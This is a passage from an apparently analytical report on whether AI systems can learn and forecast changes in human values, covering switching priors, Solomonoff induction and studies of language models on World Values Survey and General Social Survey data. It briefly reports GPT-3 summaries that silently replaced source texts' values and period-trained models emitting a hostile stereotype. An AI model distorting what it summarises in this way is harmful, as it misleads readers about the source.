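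A neural network can even learn such a prior from examples. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sequences of zeros and ones in which the share of ones changed at hidden moments. In one version, the share changed halfway through with probability one half, and the same rule applied to each half, and so on. On 10,000 such sequences, a trained network with fixed weights predicted as well as the best possible predictor. It adapted by keeping the sequence so far in memory.

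Fixed weights are therefore less of an obstacle than they appear. Genewein and colleagues also proved that a model without memory, however large, can't in general match the best predictor. The *Goofus & Gallant* classifier has no memory in this sense, because it judges each sentence separately. Training it to use a record of recent judgements could help more than making it bigger.

But human values provide much less training data. Genewein and colleagues could generate as many histories as they liked, all with the same pattern of switches. Each society has only one history, and surveys cover at most a few decades of it.

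### What each switch costs

The jump model does well if real jumps are about as frequent as it assumes. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) proves guarantees that don't depend on when or why the target switches. Its method combines the predictions of several "experts", which are rival predictors. In the town, one expert might always put the chance that the next judgement is approval at 13 per cent, and another might always put it at 62 per cent.

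Ordinary Bayesian updating handles these two badly. After 1,000 judgements at the old rate, the odds against the 62 per cent expert are about $10^{225}$ to 1. The new judgements would take almost eight years to reverse that. (The counting learner took even longer to reach a majority because it considered every rate in between.)

Herbster and Warmuth's Fixed Share algorithm keeps any expert from falling so far behind. After each judgement, it moves a small fraction $\alpha$ of every expert's weight to the others. If $\alpha$ is one thousandth, the 62 per cent expert always keeps about a thousandth of the total weight, and it takes the lead after roughly a dozen new judgements. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) explains that the method is the same as ordinary Bayesian updating when $\alpha$ is zero.

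To measure performance, divide the history into $k+1$ segments separated by $k$ switches and pick the best expert for each segment with hindsight. The algorithm has to work without hindsight, and its extra loss over a history of $\ell$ judgements is at most of the order of

$$k\log n+k\log\frac{\ell}{k}$$

where $n$ is the number of experts. Roughly speaking, $k\log n$ is the cost of finding the right expert after each switch, and the other term is the cost of not knowing when the switches happen.

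Suppose there are 101 experts, one for each whole percentage from 0 to 100, and the town makes 10,000 judgements over a century. Leaving out constant factors, the expression comes to about 14 for one switch, 115 for ten and 922 for a hundred. The learner can follow a society that changes its mind once a generation with little extra loss, but yearly changes add much more because the learner has to search for the best expert again each time. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) reports similar bounds for an infinite set of experts, which would allow for every approval rate, not just whole percentages.

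Values sometimes return to an earlier state, as they partly did in some countries after the Soviet collapse. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) is one of several papers on this kind of return. A learner that keeps a record of which experts did well before can switch back to them with less extra error than it would incur in finding new ones. This is another reason to keep some old evidence.

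These guarantees cover only the judgements the learner receives, so if a campaign supplied those judgements, the algorithm would follow the campaign. The guarantees also compare the algorithm only with the listed experts. If the only experts were those for 13 and 20 per cent, the algorithm could do nearly as well as the better one and still be more than 40 points off.

### When the truth is not on the list

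If a hypothesis has a prior probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised reserving probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Even a very small prior probability lets the learner adapt quickly. If it starts with odds of a million to one in favour of 13 per cent over 62 per cent, about 21 of the town's new judgements make the two equally probable.

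Zero probabilities in a prior can be hard to spot. The ordinary counting learner gives some probability to every approval rate between 0 and 100 per cent, but all its hypotheses assume that the rate stays the same. It therefore gives zero probability to the rate having changed, and even a hundred years of new judgements would not raise that probability. A prior can also leave out the truth when the corpus lacks the relevant concepts.

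Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens to a Bayesian learner when none of its hypotheses is true. Under certain conditions, its probability ends up on the hypotheses closest to the truth. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states the result using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a hypothesis $Q$ predicts data from the true source $P$:

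$$D(P\|Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Suppose the learner considers only approval rates of 13 and 30 per cent, while the true rate is 62. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the true rate is 0.65 for 13 per cent and 0.22 for 30. After 100 typical judgements, the evidence favours 30 per cent by a factor of nearly $10^{19}$. The learner is then almost certain of a figure that is 32 points too low, because it has compared 30 per cent only with 13.

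Berk also showed that a learner may never settle on one answer. If a town is evenly divided and the learner considers only 30 and 70 per cent approval, both hypotheses are equally wrong. Each approval shifts the odds towards 70 per cent, and each disapproval shifts them back by the same factor. The learner will at times be almost certain of 30 per cent and at other times almost certain of 70, even though opinion in the town has not changed.

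Berk's theorem is about a fixed source, but a prior over change can fail in much the same way. Consider a learner whose only hypotheses are "approval never changes" and "approval rises by a point a year." If approval in a town rose and then began to fall, neither hypothesis would describe the reversal, but the learner could still become quite confident in the less bad one and forecast a rise.

### Solomonoff's universal prior

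Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that leaves out no pattern a computer could produce. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, it considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simple ones. Let $K(\nu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes hypothesis $\nu$. The prior weight of the hypothesis is

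$$w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$$

so each additional bit halves the weight. The learner predicts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses:

$$M(x)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The list includes steady approval, drift, jumps, trends and a cycle that reverses every 40 years. It also includes rules linking approval to wages or to the share of women in paid work, if the learner receives data on these.

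Solomonoff proved a remarkably strong bound on this learner's errors. Let $S_n$ be the expected squared difference between its probability and the true one at the $n$th prediction, and let $\mu$ be the process that really produces the judgements. In the form that *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives for yes-or-no data,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}S_n\le\frac{K(\mu)\ln 2}{2}$$

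The total squared error over an endless future is finite, and its upper bound is proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true process. If a 1,000-bit program could produce the town's whole pattern of changing opinion, the total would be at most about 347. An error of 49 points adds 0.24 to that total, so the learner could expect to be that wrong on at most about 1,440 judgements, or a little over 14 years' worth.

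A learner with one fixed prior can therefore learn to follow values that change in any computable pattern, as long as it keeps receiving evidence. If it stopped hearing from the town, it could only extrapolate from what it had already heard, and the bound would no longer apply to its forecasts.

The bound is also weak for erratic histories, since a sudden switch to something more complicated makes the shortest program longer. The learner matches the true probabilities, but these may not be informative. If a norm really has a 50 per cent chance of reversing next decade, even a perfect learner can only give a reversal even odds.

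Earlier evidence can reduce the learner's later errors. The *Treatise* gives a further bound for predictions made after some initial evidence. This bound depends mainly on the length of the shortest program for the true process given that evidence. If past changes in values resemble future ones, a dated record of the past changes shortens the program.

Nobody can build the full learner, because no program can compute its predictions exactly. Each prediction is a sum over infinitely many hypotheses. A program can produce increasingly close lower estimates of that sum, but no program can calculate how far off they are. A practical version has to leave out some hypotheses, and the true one may again be among them.

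Program length also depends on the programming language. A pattern that takes ten bits in one language might take a thousand in another. With enough evidence the difference stops mattering, but it can dominate predictions when there is little evidence, such as predictions of what people will approve of in 2060. The *Treatise* concedes that there is no agreed standard language.

### Did values change at all?

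So far, the learner has only had to predict judgements. Predicting that 62 per cent of residents will approve of a stay-at-home father is easier than finding out what they value, because several explanations fit the same figure:

| Explanation | What happened in the town | If the old circumstances returned |
|---|---|---|
| Values changed | Residents stopped caring whether the father or the mother earns the money. | Approval stays near 62%. |
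| Circumstances changed | Residents always thought that whichever parent could find work should earn. The mill that employed men closed, and a hospital began hiring women. | Approval falls back towards 13%. |
| People erred | Residents still disapprove when they think it over, but many repeat a line from a popular television series. | Approval depends on whether they notice the mistake. |

Suppose 87 in 100 residents still disapprove on reflection. For the last explanation to yield 62 per cent, 49 of those 87, or 56 per cent, would have to state a view they don't hold. That may be hard to believe, but the reason for doubting it comes from outside the judgements. If all three explanations give the judgements the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the same number, and rescaling them to sum to one restores their original values. A million more answers to the same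 question wouldn't change the learner's probabilities for the three explanations.

Researchers could ask residents what they would think if the mill reopened, or visit a similar town whose mill never closed. This evidence would help a good deal to separate a change in values from a change in circumstances. Separating values from mistakes is harder, because calling an answer a mistake requires a standard for judging it.

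Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of what an agent wants and how it plans. They prove that behaviour never determines a unique division into wants and planning, even if researchers watch the agent in as many situations as they like. For example, a father who says he wants to be with his children but stays late at the office every evening may care more about his career than he admits, or he may care most about his children and be bad at leaving work.

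Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. One very simple account is that the father always does what he wants, which would count every weakness as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even a reasonable preference for simplicity isn't enough to distinguish the true division between a person's values and mistakes from others that would lead an assistant to serve that person badly. Solomonoff's learner could therefore predict every answer in the town without being able to separate the residents' values from their mistakes.

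They conclude that the learner needs "normative" assumptions, which it can't derive from observation alone. One such assumption might be that people's judgements reflect their values better when they are informed, calm and free to speak. People rely on such assumptions about one another every day and agree on many cases, so the theorem doesn't make the task hopeless. Stories may help supply these assumptions, because a novel often shows that a character was deceived or came to regret a choice.

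But ideas about what counts as a mistake also change. A storyteller in 1955 could have written about a father who stayed at home, regretted it and went back to work, and many readers would have thought staying at home was the mistake.

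## Do language models know how values have changed?

The learners in the previous section heard new judgements every year. A large language model learns from text collected before a certain date, and learns nothing more unless its developers retrain it or a user supplies new text. But its training text covers far more than one year, and may include novels from the 1880s, newspapers from 1955, recent arguments about parental leave and history books that compare these periods.

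A model trained on such a collection might therefore contain information about how values changed as well as the latest values. This makes language models the best available way to test whether a fixed prior can also be a prior over how values change.

The test has to measure two kinds of accuracy. Snapshot accuracy is how well a model describes a society's values at one date. Change accuracy is how well it reproduces the direction, speed and reversals of change in those values. In the invented town, approval of stay-at-home fathers rose from 5 per cent in 1955 to 75 per cent in 2025. A model that gives 75 per cent for both years is right about 2025 but misses the change. One that gives 15 per cent for 1955 and 85 per cent for 2025 is ten points too high each time but gets the 70-point rise right.

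### Forty countries and four models

Daryani and colleagues measured both kinds of accuracy on the cultural map they had rebuilt from the World Values Survey. They had 134 national surveys from the same 40 countries, with at least three from each. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus.

The researchers gave each model the ten survey questions behind the map and asked what share of a population would choose each answer. One version of the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", another named the country, and a third added the year of a survey. They asked each question ten times with each version, averaged the answers, and placed the averages on the map using the same formula as for the survey data.

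| | Gemini | Claude | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the latest survey, in map units | 0.153 | 0.177 | 0.193 | 0.238 |
| Average lag behind the latest survey, in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Agreement on overall direction | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Share of the change reproduced | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |
| Agreement step by step | 0.404 | 0.350 | 0.288 | 0.258 |
| Agreement with the steps shuffled | 0.281 | 0.265 | 0.240 | 0.255 |
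| Reversals reproduced, out of six | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The models estimated countries' latest positions well. Their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units away from a country's latest position when the prompt didn't name the country, and 0.15 to 0.24 units away when it did. For comparison, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map. The average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had four of the five largest errors. Most of their languages have plenty of text online, so a shortage of data may not be the reason.

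To measure the lag, the researchers asked each model about a country without giving a year, then found the survey its answer most resembled. They did this for the 36 countries whose values had changed appreciably. The closest survey was on average between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one, and the latest surveys were themselves several years old.

I doubt this shows the models' picture of the world is seven years out of date. No survey comes after the latest one, so errors can make a model look behind but not ahead. A model that picked one of each country's surveys at random would pick the latest in about 11 of the 36 countries. Claude's answers were closest to the latest survey in 13 countries and GPT's in 15, which isn't much better. Claude's average distance was 0.180 from the latest survey and 0.184 from the one before, so its errors were too large to show which survey its answers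 matched better. The evidence that the answers resemble recent surveys more than older ones is stronger for Gemini and Qwen, whose answers were closest to the latest survey in 20 and 21 countries.

### Why direction is easy to get right

To measure change accuracy, Daryani and colleagues used the prompts that named a year. They compared each country's movement between its first and last surveys with the movement in the model's answers for the same years. The agreement score is the cosine of the angle between the two movements, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The models' median scores, from 0.71 to 0.89, seem high.

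But almost all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values. A model could score well by applying this trend to every country, without information about any of them.

Suppose a country became more secular between 2000 and 2010, with no other change, and then moved the same distance towards self-expression between 2010 and 2020. A model that predicts the same diagonal move in both decades gets the overall direction exactly right and scores 1. It scores 0.71 on each decade, because each predicted step is 45 degrees away from the true one. Swapping the two predicted steps wouldn't change the scores, so the predictions contain no information about when each change happened.

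To test this, the researchers scored each model's steps between surveys, then shuffled the steps so that they no longer matched the right periods and scored them again. If a model's steps reflect when a country changed, shuffling them should lower its score. Gemini's score fell by 0.123 and Claude's by 0.085, although Claude's result only just reached statistical significance. The falls for GPT (0.049) and Qwen (0.003) could be due to chance.

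The shuffle is a weak test for countries with only three surveys, because the two steps between surveys can only swap places. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, shuffling lowered the score by 0.204 for Gemini, 0.158 for Claude and 0.101 for GPT, all statistically significant, while Qwen's score still showed no significant fall. So three of the four models probably contain some information about when countries changed, but most of each model's score remained after the shuffle.

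The models also made the past too similar to the present. In the ten countries whose values had changed in a steady direction, they reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of the change. Qwen produced the largest changes and was the least accurate about when they happened, as one would expect if it applied a worldwide trend to every country.

The models made the opposite error in Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus, overstating change where values had barely moved. The median change in these countries was 0.097 units in the surveys, but ranged from 0.113 in Gemini's answers to 0.170 in GPT's. GPT's figure was about 75 per cent higher than the surveys', but Gemini's was only slightly higher, and four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

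### Countries that turned back

A model that only continues a trend should fail on countries where the trend reversed. Seven countries seemed to show a reversal, but Vietnam's didn't appear in a separate measure of similar values. The researchers therefore tested four models on the other six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), which gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal.

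The models' answers turned by at least 120 degrees at the right survey in seven of the 24 cases. This may be no better than chance, because steps in random directions would produce a turn that sharp a third of the time, or in eight cases. Some of the turns also involved very little movement. For Zimbabwe, Claude's answers turned back at the right survey but covered only 19 per cent of the real distance. In four of the seven cases, the answers also covered at least half of the real distance: Japan for Claude and GPT, Indonesia for GPT, and Jordan for Gemini.

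A prior over change would be most useful for reversals, since a simple trend line handles steady change well enough. People in the invented town could learn from a model with these weaknesses that acceptance of stay-at-home fathers had grown since 1955, but the model would be a poor guide to whether acceptance had recently begun to fall.

### Asking in a different way

The models may contain more information about how values have changed than these prompts revealed. Daryani and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn only that naming a year isn't enough to draw it out. Other experiments confirm that the form of the question matters a good deal, although they tested values at single points in time.

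In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of asking the same survey question. They asked the question in a country's language without mentioning the country, told the model that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as if it came from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. They used 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of language and country, and collected 21,008 responses from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B.

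They measured how far each answer was from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer it came than the model's answer in English with no country named:

| How the prompt put the question | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
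| Predict how someone from there would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models and made no difference for Claude. For GPT, it reduced the distance from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions. The models also did better on countries that differ strongly from the English-speaking world. For Britain, Canada and the United States, asking Qwen for a prediction made its answers worse.

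These distances overstate the models' errors because each model had to choose a single answer, while people in the same country give different answers. If 62 per cent of a country's people answer yes and the model chooses yes, the distance is still 0.38. The prediction prompt was also slightly inconsistent. Its question was how someone from the country would answer, but like every other prompt it included an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if uncertain. A clearer prompt might have produced better predictions.

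Asking for percentages avoids the first problem. Gong, Sanders and Schneier tested this in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), using GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model. They took 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults and divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they had the model play a member of the group 20 times, and also asked it once for the whole distribution of answers. The single request came closer to the real distribution in 77 per cent of 1,680 comparisons.

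When the model played individuals, their answers agreed far too much, which would hide a changing norm. If approval of stay-at-home fathers rose from 13 to 40 per cent and all 20 simulated residents kept giving the majority's answer, the simulated poll would show no approval in either year. Daryani and colleagues asked for distributions of answers, so their results don't have this flaw.

Some attitudes change within weeks, and models may misjudge them even when they can search the web. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, used predictions that researchers had collected from several models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. They compared nine versions of the models with five polls on whether people had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. All nine overestimated her favourability. The median prediction was about 60 per cent, some 10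 to 15 points above the average poll, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80 per cent. The errors for Donald Trump were smaller and depended on the poll. Versions that could search the internet were not consistently more accurate.

The comparison isn't exact, since the models had to give the result of a future exit poll of voters and most of the benchmark polls covered a wider group. That difference could hardly explain an error of 30 points or more. The models also date from 2024, and opinions of a politician aren't values. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's answers will match current opinion because it has access to current news.

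### Models trained only on old text

Much of the text about 1913 in a modern model's training data is by people who knew what happened in 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that showing a modern model examples of period prose didn't make it write consistently in the period's style. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. The paper tentatively concludes that researchers may have to train a model on period text from the start.

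Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a certain date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, or fragments of words, of text that ends in 1913. Talkie, a larger model, learned from 260 billion tokens of English ending in 1930. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of the model, reports a test on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The model had more difficulty predicting the wording of descriptions of events after its cutoff, especially those from the 1950s. Keeping later text out takes some effort. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of Classical Chinese, reports using a modern language model to sort the books by date.

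A period model is the closest thing to the frozen 1955 model described at the start of this report, and it does carry its period's norms. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) were trained on text published before 1918. Given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a population report, with made-up, contradictory figures. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, it produced a birth notice.

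These few examples show what the models can produce but not how often they would produce it, because the sample is small and the phrase encouraged prejudiced output. *Wieszcz-XIX* argues against suppressing such output, because historians need a model that reflects its sources. A prior over how values change would also need this unfiltered material.

Even an unfiltered period model doesn't show how common an opinion was in its time. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences. One came from a 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband can support her. They asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to predict how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would complete some of the sentences. Before and after this task, participants rated how much people 100 years ago valued being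 kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who predicted Talkie's answers, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who predicted GPT-5.5's.

Yakura and colleagues warn that such a conversation doesn't establish what people of the period believed. Talkie's sources include newspapers, patents and court cases, so they reflect who got into print and what libraries kept. Pollsters first asked the survey questions in 1936 or later, so there are no answers from 1930 to compare with Talkie's. The participants nevertheless lowered their opinion of real people because of what a model wrote.

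A series of period models could also show change. According to daily.dev, researchers at the University of Zurich are building a family of models called Ranke-4B, with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* lists reconstructing past beliefs among the aims of this kind of work. Asking all five models the same question would give an answer for each date. But if each model learns from everything published before its cutoff, the differences between their answers will understate the change. The 1946 model would resemble the learner in the previous section that counted every old judgement in full.

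### What a survey answer reveals about behaviour

Most of these prompts ask what other people think, so they test how well a model predicts opinion, not the values that guide its own behaviour. A model could write a warm letter of resignation for a man who wants to become a stay-at-home father whether or not it correctly estimates that most Americans in 1955 disapproved of such fathers. The results on change are therefore evidence about whether a language model could serve as a prior over changes in values, but they can't show that its advice is out of date.

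Prompts that ask for the model's own answer seem more relevant, but the answer depends on who is asking. Wedgwood and colleagues found that the sentence "I am from" followed by a country moved the four models' answers by 0.15 to 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for a change of language alone. Qwen's answers ended up slightly further from what people in the user's country think. A model's survey score therefore depends partly on the prompt. It is also debatable whether a model should adjust its answers to the user at all, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position.

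A better way to find out which values a model applies is to give it a task and see which values appear in the result. In an early example, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. They had access to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, in 2021, before its developers had done much to adjust its behaviour.

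Some summaries replaced the values in the original text with different ones. They presented an Australian firearms policy as a threat to liberty and turned an appeal by German chancellor Angela Merkel to help refugees into an argument for controlling immigration. They also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice based on fixed ideas about men and women. Summaries of United Nations documents kept the original values better, perhaps because committees from many countries had already agreed on the wording.

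GPT-3 gave an opinion on guns without being asked for one. Johnson and colleagues attribute such shifts in values to its training text, which was over 93 per cent English and drew heavily on American sources. They give examples but do not measure how often the shifts occur, and the model no longer exists, so their findings are weak evidence about current systems. The shifts were also between the values of different cultures rather than different periods.

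The same method would work for historical periods. Researchers could ask a model to summarise a story from 1955 in which neighbours disapprove of a stay-at-home father. A good summary would include their disapproval, but the model shouldn't repeat it to a father who asks for advice today. A survey prompt can't show whether a model separates describing past values from giving advice now.

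## Can retraining or forecasting keep a system in step with values?

Language models reproduce the general direction of value change better than its reversals, and their knowledge ends with their training data. Developers can update a model by retraining it on new judgements, or train it on a forecast of how values will change. They can also leave the model unchanged and have it infer people's norms as it interacts with them.

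In the invented town, approval of stay-at-home fathers rises by one percentage point a year. If developers retrained an assistant on a two-year-old survey, its estimate would be two points too low. A correct forecast would remove that error. An assistant that reads norms could start with no estimate and learn from how the neighbours treat the father at the school gate.

Forecasting can't easily improve on retraining when values change this slowly. Even American acceptance of same-sex relations rose by only about 1.6 points a year between 1990 and 2021, so a model retrained on two-year-old surveys would on average have been about three points too low. A forecast is worth using only if its error is smaller than that. Forecasting could matter more if nobody can retrain a system for decades, or if a system that always copies present values helps keep them in place.

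### Nine centuries of simulated people

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had the second worry and ran the first large comparison of retraining and forecasting. They collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, laws and speeches dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, on that century's text. These 18 models represented the people of their centuries, but the tests used only the smaller model for each century.

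To compare values, the researchers put 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and outlooks on life to a model and condensed its answers into 19 numbers. They then scored how closely two models' lists matched, up to a maximum of 1. An AI system had to complete three tasks:

- In Follow, the system learns the preferences of each century in turn and has to match the values of that century. A perfect score is 8.
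- In Predict, it receives the same information but earns more for matching the values of later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
- In Coevolve, influence runs both ways. The researchers train the simulated people on the system's answers as well as on those of the next century, then check how far their values have moved along the historical path. A perfect score is again 45.

In each century, the system updates itself by the rule

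$$\theta_{\text{new}}=A(\theta_{\text{start}},\,\omega_n)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the system's parameters, $\omega_n$ is the set of preferences from century $n$ and $A$ is a training method. The starting point can be the system from the previous century or the original one. Forecasting uses the same rule but replaces $\omega_n$ with estimated preferences for a later century.

Qiu and colleagues tried two training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the pairs of answers, without a second model.

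### The extrapolation formula

First-order extrapolation continues a straight line through the last two observations. Second-order extrapolation continues a curve through the last three. If these are $y_{n-2}$, $y_{n-1}$ and $y_n$, the forecasts for one and two steps ahead are

$$\tilde y_{n+1}=3y_n-3y_{n-1}+y_{n-2}$$

$$\tilde y_{n+2}=6y_n-8y_{n-1}+3y_{n-2}$$

American acceptance of same-sex relations was 13 per cent in 1990, 29 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2010. The quadratic curve through these points gives forecasts of $3\times42-3\times29+13=52$ per cent for 2020 and $6\times42-8\times29+3\times13=59$ per cent for 2030. Acceptance rose by 16 points in the first decade and 13 in the second, so the curve continues the slowdown with rises of 10 and 7. But acceptance had already reached 57 per cent by 2018, above the forecast for 2020.

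The large multipliers also magnify small errors. If the figure for 2010 were 43 per cent instead of 42, the forecast for 2030 would rise from 59 to 65.

ProgressGym extrapolates choices between two answers, which it codes as 1 and −1. Suppose 1 means that a practice is wrong and −1 that it is acceptable. If the answers for the last three centuries were −1, −1 and 1, the forecast for two centuries ahead is $6+8-3=11$. The method converts this number into extra copies of the "wrong" verdict in the training data, up to a limit of five.

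If the change had come a century earlier, the choices would have been −1, 1 and 1, and the forecast would be $6-8-3=-5$, a return to accepting the practice. The forecast would thus be wrong for a norm that changed once and then stayed the same, as the condemnation of slavery did in much of the world. This result follows from the formula in the paper's theorem. The main text gives a slightly different rule, which uses one fewer observation and would not have this problem.

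### What the scores mean

| Update rule | Starting point | Follow, DPO | Follow, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Predict, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the present | Previous system | 7.03 | 3.58 | 31.68 | 23.25 |
| Retrain on the present | Original system | 6.91 | 4.28 | 31.34 | 16.84 |
| First-order forecast, one century ahead | Previous system | 6.95 | 0.58 | 31.33 | 5.09 |
| First-order forecast, one century ahead | Original system | 6.78 | 6.24 | 31.00 | 27.16 |
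| Second-order forecast, two centuries ahead | Previous system | 6.68 | 2.55 | 30.07 | 18.07 |
| Second-order forecast, two centuries ahead | Original system | 6.62 | 6.75 | 29.81 | 29.49 |

With DPO, repeated retraining scored highest at following (7.03), and second-order extrapolation from the original system scored lowest (6.62). This isn't surprising, because the extrapolating system is aimed two centuries ahead and graded on the present. But retraining also did best on Predict, which was meant to reward foresight. With DPO, forecasting beat retraining only on Coevolve, where second-order extrapolation scored 38.96 and retraining scored 36.65.

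With RLHF, whether forecasting or repeated retraining was better at following depended on the starting point. When both built on the previous century's system, retraining scored 3.58 and forecasting 2.55. When both started afresh, forecasting scored 6.75 and retraining 4.28. Comparing forecasting's 6.75 with retraining's 3.58 mixes the two starting points.

Many of the low scores also have little to do with values. Repeated training sometimes left a system unable to follow instructions, and the researchers gave it zero for any round when it produced no usable answers. A system that scored 0.9 in four rounds and broke down in the other four would get 3.6 in total. Qiu and colleagues attribute second-order extrapolation's good results with RLHF to its stability.

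The table has no row for a frozen model, so it doesn't show how much retraining or forecasting helps. A frozen model might have scored quite well, since the models of all nine centuries gave similar answers to some groups of questions, such as those on moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic parts of morality have been fairly stable throughout history.

Another explanation is that all nine models started as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, and further training on medieval writing doesn't remove that knowledge. The medieval training texts also contained modern language. One sample dated 1269 is in modern English and opens with a transcriber's note, and the researchers used another modern language model to clean up the texts and translate old English into modern English. When a user asks the larger 13th-century model about God and the king, its reply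 sounds more like an encyclopaedia than a person of that time: "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God."

Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They say that their simulated people reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that nearly all the text is in English. Models trained only on old text, like those in the previous section, would simulate people of the past better, though there may be too little text from the earliest centuries to train them. The experiment is most useful as a design for comparing update rules, and it gives little reason to prefer forecasting to retraining.

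### Forecasting surveys

Later researchers have tested forecasts against surveys, which at least record real people's answers. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026), a single-author preprint, Max Ghenis gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the General Social Survey's results on 16 questions up to 2010 and asked it to forecast the 2024 results. Its forecasts were off by an average of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change.

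The preprint reports that the model correctly predicted the direction of change for 15 of the 16 questions, or 94 per cent. But its table marks two forecasts as wrong, so the correct count is 14, or 88 per cent. Someone who predicted that every percentage would rise would have been right on 13.

The model also forecast changes of only two or three points from the 2010 figures for 14 of the 16 questions. For instance, it forecast that support for legal abortion for any reason would rise from 44 to 46 per cent, but support reached 60. The two forecasts of larger changes, on health spending and legal marijuana, account for nearly half of the model's advantage over assuming no change. Adding three points to every 2010 figure would have given an average error of 7.5 points.

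The 14-year forecast may also have had help from later data, because GPT-3.5's training data runs to September 2021 and could have included survey results up to 2018. If it did, those results may have helped with some questions, but they seem to have had little effect overall. In 2018, 56 per cent of Americans said the country spent too little on improving conditions for Black people, yet the model forecast 37 per cent for 2024, when the real figure was 51.

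For a cleaner test, Ghenis used GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, before NORC collected the 2024 answers. He gave it figures for acceptance of same-sex relations up to 2021, when acceptance was 62 per cent. It forecast 69 per cent for 2024, with a 90 per cent chance of a figure between 66 and 72. The actual figure was 55. A forecast of no change from 2021 would have halved the error. The prompt left out the 2022 result of 61 per cent, which was public before the model's cutoff and would have suggested that the rise had stopped.

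GPT-4o was overconfident on other questions too. In forecasts from 2021 to 2024, its ranges should have contained the real figure 80 per cent of the time but did so only 59 per cent of the time. Ghenis widened the ranges to correct for this, and the one for support for legal marijuana in 2050 now runs from 57 to 103 per cent.

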